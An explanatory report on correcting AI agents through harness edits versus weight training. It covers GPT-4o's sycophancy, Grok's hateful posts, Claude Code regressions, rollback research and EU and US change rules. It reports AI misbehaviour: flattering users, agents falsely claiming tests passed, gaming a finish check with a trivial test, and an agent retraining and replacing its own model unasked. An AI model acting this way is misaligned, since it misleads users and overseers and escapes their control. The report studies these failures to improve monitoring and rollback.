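In its fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI attributed the flattery mainly to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The prompt may also have contributed. Keeping the new model and relying on the new prompt would have left the effects of this training in place.

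Returning to the old version let OpenAI end the harm before investigating which change was responsible. But it also withdrew the rest of the update, which included work on memory and fresher data.

Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It released the model anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training and system prompts, which are new changes with their own risks.

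### Grok's retired instructions

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July caused Grok to receive old instructions that were no longer meant to be in use. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update went live.

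To find the cause, xAI ran *ablations*, removing parts of the instructions to see how Grok's behaviour changed. It identified three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. A reviewer might well have approved the last two, but xAI found that they led Grok to reinforce hateful views already expressed in a thread.

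A reviewer who read only the intended prompt could not have seen these lines, because other code added them. Developers should therefore record the complete input the model receives, as well as the files the harness assembles it from. The explanation comes only from xAI, but it is specific enough to be useful.

Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in February, in which several X users found a line in Grok's published system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said it reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. Because the prompt was public, the users could name the exact change, and xAI did not have to search for it.

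### Seven weeks of trouble in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding agent in 2026. Anthropic says all three were in the software around the model, so in principle each was easy to undo.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks, because long pauses had made the program look frozen. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed with the default. On 7 April, it reversed the change. The company knew what it had changed, so most of the delay came from deciding whether to change it back.

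The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the harness clear it at every later turn, so the agent kept working but gradually lost track of why it was doing what it was doing. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments also hid it, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code with all the relevant code available, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

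The third was a line in the system prompt, added on 16 April, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then ran a wider set of tests, removing prompt lines one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

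The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback or reproduce the problems.

### Quick withdrawal and slow detection

| Change | Released | What happened next | Withdrawn or fixed | Time in use |
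|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Harm clear by 27 April | 28–29 April | About 5 days |
| Grok's old instructions | 7 July 2025 | Noticed the next morning | 8 July | 16 hours |
| Claude Code's effort setting | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon afterwards | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code's caching bug | 26 March 2026 | More than a week to find the cause | 10 April | 15 days |
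| Claude Code's length limits | 16 April 2026 | Found by removing lines | 20 April | 4 days |

Two of the harness changes lasted longer than the GPT-4o update, even though restoring the old GPT-4o took a whole day. Five cases are too few to show which kind of correction developers usually undo faster, but they show that withdrawing a change quickly saves little time if the harm is hard to notice or its cause is hard to find.

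The size of the harm explains part of the difference. Suppose a bad fix raises a failure rate from p to p′. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judged runs needed both before and after the change is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)²

If the rate of false reports rises from 8% to 10%, the company needs about 3,200 runs in each of the two sets it compares to detect the change. At 200 judged runs a day, collecting the second set would take 16 days. A rise to 30% would need only about 46 runs per set, or less than six hours. The company would therefore detect flagrant misconduct like Grok's much sooner than a small decline in code quality.

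Sometimes no single change is responsible for a decline. If the admission gate lets each edit break up to 0.5% of the runs that worked before, ten edits that pass it can together break nearly 5%. To catch this, Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes comparing the agent's important abilities with those of a fixed reference version instead of the latest one. Lonkar also proposes releasing each change to a limited group first, to reduce the harm done before anyone notices it. The scheme hasn't been tested on a real agent. Anthropic has adopted similar precautions, including gradual releases for changes that might make the agent less capable and a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt.

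### When other edits depend on the bad one

Reverting a text file is easy if nobody has edited it since the correction. But some agents change their own harness while they run, for example by installing tools, reordering checks or opening network connections. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could also supply a working way to undo such changes.

Undoing a change requires information that the change may destroy. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, you can't tell from the new setting that the old value was 30, or whether there was a limit at all. In *EvoUndo*, the model therefore wrote one program to record the old state and another to restore it. The researchers applied each change and then its undo to many starting states, and compared each result with the original state.

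The model produced a change that achieved its purpose in 478 of 600 tasks, but the undo failed the test in 197 of those 478 (41.2%). Most of the failures came from the limited commands available for writing an undo, which didn't cover files, network connections or the order of checks. None involved a plain configuration change. With a larger set of commands and up to four further attempts, the model repaired 180 of the 197. The 41.2% therefore overstates how many harness edits are irreversible, but developers still can't assume that an agent's own edits come with a working undo.

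Restoring a copy of the affected parts, saved beforehand, worked better than running the model's undo programs. Restoring the copy succeeded in all 300 test tasks when other changes had touched different parts of the harness, while the programs succeeded in 243. Both methods did worse when other changes had touched the same part, with the copy succeeding in 159 tasks and the programs in 131.

The company could have the same problem with its finish check. If a developer later edits the same lines so that the check recognises logs from a new test runner, restoring the file from before the finish check would delete that work too. Reverting only the original edit might leave code that refers to a function that no longer exists. Other things are more likely to depend on a bad fix the longer it stays in use.

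### What remains after a revert

The effects of a harness fix can persist in an agent's memory after the fix is removed. If the agent has noted that one trivial test satisfies the finish check, it may later copy that note into a summary or a reusable skill, and deleting the original won't remove the copies. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related topics, calls rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of such memory.

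*ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that keeps versions of an agent's whole memory so that a user can return it to an earlier state. Established memory benchmarks such as LoCoMo don't test this ability. Like restoring a checkpoint, returning the memory to an earlier state also removes everything useful the agent has learned since then. To remove only the effects of the finish check, the company would need to know which harness version was running when the agent wrote each note, and which later notes drew on that note.

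Changing the harness or the weights cannot undo what an agent has already done. Fixing Grok's instructions did not remove its posts from X, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that the company was working to remove them. The incident later affected Grok again through web search. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that its newer model, Grok 4, searched the web when asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had removed the original cause a week earlier, but the model could still find the meme, so the company had to add instructions telling it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

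Sah and colleagues recommend compensating for irreversible effects. Anthropic did this when it reset usage limits for all Claude Code subscribers, some of whom had probably used up their allowance faster because of the caching bug. The reset doesn't repair any bad code that users accepted from the agent during those weeks. The company in the example would have to restore the shared database from a backup and tell the other teams which results were wrong.

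A bad harness fix can be even harder to undo once its effects are in the training data. The model that Ye and colleagues trained kept most of its working habits after they removed the improved harness, and a harmful habit could survive too. If the company has already trained its model on runs produced with a bad check, deleting the check leaves the trained habit in place. The company should store the harness version with every run so it can find the affected runs and keep them out of later training.

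### When the old harness no longer gives the old behaviour

Restoring the harness to its earlier version brings back the old behaviour only if the model, its settings and the tools' responses have stayed the same. For agents that run on another company's model, Akhtyamov recommends keeping the model version and settings fixed, recording the tools' responses, and regularly running the same set of test prompts. He did not test these measures.

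*Pinning* a model means requesting one exact release instead of whichever is newest. This prevents an unnoticed replacement for as long as the provider keeps that release available. Without pinning, reverting a harness edit can produce a combination of harness and model that never existed before. For example, Anthropic added its length limits together with Opus 4.7, partly because that model wrote more than its predecessor. Someone who removed the limits and also restored the rest of the prompt from before the release would be running Opus 4.7 with old instructions that were not written for it.

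Recorded tool responses help developers tell a change in the model from a change in its surroundings. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that stores every model or tool response under a code computed from the exact request. When developers replay a run, the system supplies the stored responses instead of making new calls. In strict mode, it compares the new run with the record step by step and reports the first difference. Developers can also copy a run up to the point where a harness edit took effect and continue it with the old harness, without repeating the earlier calls.

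A replay that uses only stored responses can't show whether a hosted model has changed, because it never calls the model. To test for that, developers have to call the current model and use stored responses only for the tools. If the model's first output differs from the recorded one, the tools can't be the reason. Later outputs are harder to compare, because the agent may make a tool call that has no stored response. As Nakajima notes, replaying a tool call also doesn't undo any changes the original call made to the outside world.

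The fixed prompts, sometimes called *canary probes*, show whether the model itself has drifted. The company could keep a set of coding tasks with stored inputs and run them every week with the same harness and settings. It has to compare rates over repeated runs, not single answers. By the earlier calculation, it would detect a large change with a few hundred runs but could easily miss a rise in false reports from 8% to 10%. The prompts also need to include the situation the bad fix affected.

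A company that runs its own model can check more directly, by computing a digest (a short code that changes if any part of a file changes) of the weights each time it loads them. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) gives a reason to do so, because in its experiments a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the shared model it ran on without being asked. With a hosted model, the company usually can't inspect the weights and has to rely on the provider's version name and its own test prompts. It should run those prompts before it releases a correction, so that it has earlier results to compare with after a revert.

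## Using both without losing the record

In the invented coding example, the finish check corrects only 30 of the 80 false reports, because the agent can run one trivial test and then make the same claim. Training might reduce the other 50, so the company has a reason to use both corrections. But if it changes the harness and the weights at the same time, it may not be able to tell which change helped, or which one to withdraw if something goes wrong.

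### Taking turns

Three systems from 2026 alternate between updating the harness and updating the weights. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts each round with training. The model attempts each task eight times, a program marks the final answers, and the model learns to imitate its own correct attempts. The weights then stay fixed while another model reads the code, scores and trajectories of the harnesses tried so far and writes three new ones at a time. Each new harness gets one attempt at each of 256 tasks. The next round uses the highest-scoring new harness, or keeps the old one if none beats it.

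In the main experiments, WHALE follows a fixed schedule of 0.6 of a pass through the training data, then six batches of harness proposals. An adaptive version stops training when the average reward has not improved for 0.2 of a pass, and stops the harness search after two batches without a new best score. On search questions, the adaptive version scored 52.8%, against 50.1% for the best fixed schedule. But on competition maths it scored 26.5%, against 28.3%, so a well-chosen fixed schedule may do just as well.

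Switching too early raises the risk of adopting a harness that scored well by chance. This happened in one maths run with only two batches of proposals per round. The model adapted to the harness, and the researchers had to stop the run. Even six batches leave some risk. At a success rate near 50%, a score from 256 single attempts has a standard error of about 3.1 points. By the bound given earlier for picking the best of several candidates, the best of 18 could score up to 7.5 points above its true success rate, on average.

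Switching too late also lowers performance. When Kim, Lee and colleagues did all the training before any harness search, the maths score was 15.6%, against 24.8% for the main alternating schedule. They think the long training phase fitted the model too closely to a harness that was about to change.

In *Co-Harness*, Chen and colleagues revise the harness first. A critic model identifies the cause of each failed run. It suggests an edit if the fault is in the harness, such as an ambiguous prompt or a faulty tool definition, but not if the fault is in the agent's model. The system merges the most frequent and serious suggestions into one edit, which it accepts only if the targeted failures become less common and performance on a separate set of tasks does not fall. After up to five attempts, the agent's model trains on good runs collected under the new harness. The loop is meant to stop when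 no edit passes or the gains become small, but the main experiment simply ran two rounds.

*VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent's weights with reinforcement learning for a fixed period, then uses the trajectories from that training to propose one harness edit. It runs the old and new harnesses on the same validation tasks with the newly trained weights, and keeps the new harness only if it scores higher.

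| System and tasks | Harness revision alone | Training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHALE, competition maths | 0.4% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Co-Harness, competition maths | 58.5% | not compared | 78.9% |
| VACE, questions about documents | 35.3% | 38.8% | 45.3% |
| VACE, workplace tasks | 61.6% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

WHALE also beat the better of the two single methods on search questions and chess puzzles, and it led by 7.7 to 10.1 points across the three kinds of task. Restricting the harness edits to prompts lowered its scores by 4.2 to 13.0 points, so edits to the code contributed much of the gain. But Kim, Lee and colleagues report the best test score reached by any version of each method, so all these scores are somewhat too high and some of the lead may be luck.

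The Co-Harness comparison is weaker because its harness-only score comes from a single revision pass, while the combined score follows two further rounds of revision and training. It also includes no model trained under the original harness, so it is unclear from the 20.4-point gain how much the harness revisions added to training.

The VACE experiments suggest that testing each harness change before adopting it helps. VACE scored 45.3% on documents and 75.2% on workplace tasks with the test, while a version that adopted every proposal scored 40.7% and 68.3%. Qi and colleagues call this version "WHALE-style", but WHALE compares its candidates with the old harness, so the result doesn't show that VACE is better than WHALE. A schedule like SIA's, which revises the harness first and then leaves it fixed during training, scored 40.7% and 65.4%. Each method had only one training run per benchmark,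 and VACE's lead on documents was five of the 109 test questions.

Of the 44 edits proposed in VACE, 25 raised the validation score, 17 lowered it and two left it unchanged. If no edit had any effect, chance would produce about 21 rises and 21 falls. A split of 25 to 17 is well within the usual variation, so it doesn't show that 17 edits were harmful. The first edit accepted for the document questions raised the number of correct answers by two out of 53. Some rejected edits did look bad, though, including one that lowered the score from 60.4% to 49.1%.

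### A diagnosis can expire

The maths results from WHALE complicate the rule that process failures should be fixed in the harness. The untrained model hit its length limit in 96% of responses, which looks like a process failure. Harness search tested limits on response length, limits on turns and a step to recover a final answer, but the agent still succeeded in only two of 480 attempts. Training on short, correct answers cut the share of responses that hit the limit to 31%.

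A little training also made harness search more useful. In WHALE's first round, a search using 4,608 runs raised the share of responses with a readable final answer from 0.8% to 4.4%. With the untrained model, a search using ten times as many runs had raised it only from zero to 0.6%. Kim, Lee and colleagues recommend a short harness search as a diagnosis before a long training run. That is reasonable, but a developer should repeat the search after training, because a negative result applies only to the model tested.

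An edit that tested well can also stop helping after the model is trained further. Qi and colleagues describe a written skill that tells an agent to answer after looking up one document. After training, the agent may be able to combine several documents, but the skill still makes it stop at one. Co-Harness tests each edit on the model before training and then carries it over to the trained model, so an edit that has become harmful could remain. VACE tests each new edit on the latest weights but doesn't retest earlier edits individually. Occasionally removing old edits and rerunning the tasks would show which ones no longer help.

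None of the three systems rejects a bad round of training. On the document questions, VACE's validation score reached 60.4% but ended at 47.2%, because VACE tests only harness edits before accepting them and always keeps the new weights. Qi and colleagues could still use the best earlier pair of harness and weights for their final test. A company that deployed each new version immediately would have replaced the better version with the worse one.

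### Misconduct and auditability go unmeasured

All three evaluations score how well the agent completes tasks, but none counts false reports, actions beyond the agent's authority or attempts to cheat the scorer. Unless the judge penalised false reports, a loop of this kind would keep an edit that raised the task score but made them more common. This risk is realistic. When Tian and colleagues revised their 9B model's harness, its travel plans improved while the share of runs with largely unsupported claims more than tripled.

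The systems produce records that an auditor could use. Co-Harness saves accepted and rejected edits with their origin and test results, and can restore an earlier version. WHALE keeps its candidates' code and trajectories for the model that writes the next candidates, and VACE logs both scores behind each decision. But nobody tested whether an outsider could use these records to explain a change in behaviour.

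Chen and colleagues had two engineers independently label the causes of 200 failed runs. The engineers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect). They had 90 minutes for all 200, or 27 seconds per run, which is enough time to sort failures but hardly enough to audit them.

### Separating two causes

Suppose the company adds the finish check and trains the model in the same month, and false reports fall from 8% to 1.5%. It can find out what each change did by running the same tasks with all four combinations of old and new harness and old and new weights, as Tian and colleagues did for planning scores. The results might be:

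| Harness | Weights | Runs with a false report |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Original | 8.0% |
| Finish check | Original | 5.0% |
| No check | Trained | 2.0% |
| Finish check | Trained | 1.5% |

The total fall is 6.5 points. If the company counts the check first, the check accounts for 3 points and training for 3.5. If it counts training first, training accounts for 6 points and the check for 0.5. Neither split is more correct, because the two corrections overlap. The company can still tell that training works without the check (from 8% to 2%) and that the check adds little once the model is trained (from 2% to 1.5%).

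The last answer takes far more evidence than the first. The formula used earlier for detecting a bad fix gives about 200 runs per combination to tell 8% from 2%, but about 10,800 to tell 2% from 1.5%. If the company can't do that many runs, it should say it doesn't know whether the check still helps.

The four-way test takes little extra work in loops like VACE. Each round already measures three of the four combinations: the harness and weights kept from the last round, the new weights with the old harness, and the new weights with the new harness. Developers who kept the old checkpoint could complete the test by running it with the new harness. Qi and colleagues suggest testing checkpoints against different harness versions, but leave this for later work.

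The test would also help settle a claim about Co-Harness. A model trained on runs under a helpful harness may come to depend on it, which Chen and colleagues call "Harness Debt". They cite the rise in scores after each round as evidence that their method reduces this debt. But their main results don't include tests of a trained model under the original harness, so a model that had become dependent could have produced the same scores.

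### A full sequence for the false report

The company can now combine the two corrections, making one change at a time in an order that protects users from the start. The costs below are illustrative.

| Step | Record to keep | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add the finish check | The edit, the 80 flagged runs and the result of the admission gate | A few hours of work, and 4 good runs broken in every 1,000 |
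| Save the judge's reasons | Each criticism with its trajectory, the separate scores, and the versions of the judge and harness | Storage, and 13 hours for a person to check 80 runs at ten minutes each |
| Train an adapter | The training runs, every altered output, the exclusions, the settings, the starting weights and the adapter file | Preparing the runs, one training job and a repeat of the general tests |
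| Test without the check | The four rates, with the tasks, judge and versions used | 4,000 runs in a sandbox |
| Restore the check as an alarm | Every message it stops, with the model and harness versions | A person's time to read each one |
| Decide whether to retire it | A criterion written beforehand, the result and the name of the approver | At least 15 days of judged runs |

The company adds the check first because it can be written and tested in a few days and reduces false reports while the training is being prepared. From then until the end of the four-way test, the company should avoid other changes to the harness. If an urgent edit is unavoidable, the company has to repeat any comparison it could affect.

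Before training, the company should set aside some of the tasks behind the 80 flagged runs, say 20, for the later test. It then corrects each of the other 60 runs at the point of the false claim, as described earlier, and trains on the results. It should also include runs in which the tests could not start and the agent reported this. Otherwise the model may learn to keep trying to run tests that cannot run. If an example turns out to be wrong, the company can find it in the list, remove it and repeat the training from the same starting weights.

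The company must run the test without the finish check in a setting where no user will rely on the reports. The test should include tasks with broken test software, users who press for a quick answer, and claims that the check does not cover, such as having deployed the code. The judge must again determine whether the tests support the report. If the trained model still makes false reports at nearly the old rate, the company should detach the adapter and keep the check.

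If the training has worked, the company restores the check. It still holds back any final message without a test log, but now it also saves that message and alerts a person. The company can then measure how often, in ordinary use, the trained model tries to finish without testing, while still protecting users. The company should count only the first attempt in each run, because a refusal reveals the check to the agent.

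An agent that runs one trivial test never sets off the alarm, so a person still has to read a random sample of the delivered reports. The company should also avoid using the alarms as a training reward, because the model could learn to run a trivial test before finishing, which would stop the alarms without making the model more honest.

Before it looks at the results, the company should write down what would justify removing the check. If n independent runs contain no false report, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 0.1%, the company needs 3,000 such runs, or 15 days at 200 judged runs a day. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take 150 days, and the company may have replaced the model by then. At the example's 2% rate, it would expect about 60 false reports in 3,000 runs and would keep the check.

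Any decision to retire the check applies only to the model and tools that the company tested. If the company changes the model or test runner, it should restore the check until it has repeated the test. Improving the check will often be better than retiring it. The check's main harm is that it breaks 4 good runs in 1,000 when tests can't start, and letting the agent report that problem would prevent most of these failures.

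### What the rules on changes ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness, to show that the systems meet its requirements. This procedure is called a conformity assessment. Paragraph 4 of the Act's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after release, its changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

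The provision doesn't distinguish between harness and weights. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains it, gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment. Rewriting the harness could therefore require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same. A training update could qualify for the exception if the provider had planned it.

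Akhtyamov argues that harness-only correction suits this exception, because a provider can list the permitted edits and the rule for admitting them before release. That works for the fixed list of edits in his simulation, but it is harder when a language model writes the edits freely, since nobody can list every possible text in advance. A provider could also describe a training plan beforehand, with its data sources, method and tests, but could not list the weights that might result. The article doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, and Akhtyamov notes that no examiner has reviewed his proposal.

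The exception may not cover a correction like the finish check. The recital describes learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but an engineer wrote the check by hand after an unexpected failure. If the exception doesn't apply, the provider of a high-risk system would have to consider whether the edit could affect compliance. The company's coding agent would probably not be high-risk, but a bank's credit agent could be.

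These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, replaced paragraph 3 of Article 43 and left paragraph 4 unchanged. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for credit, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

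American banking rules contain less about agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance and excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, although supervisors can act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

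Akhtyamov thinks this gap strengthens the case for changing only the harness, since he offers a form of change control where none exists. But the guidance doesn't favour either kind of correction. The OCC, which regulates national banks, adds in its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.
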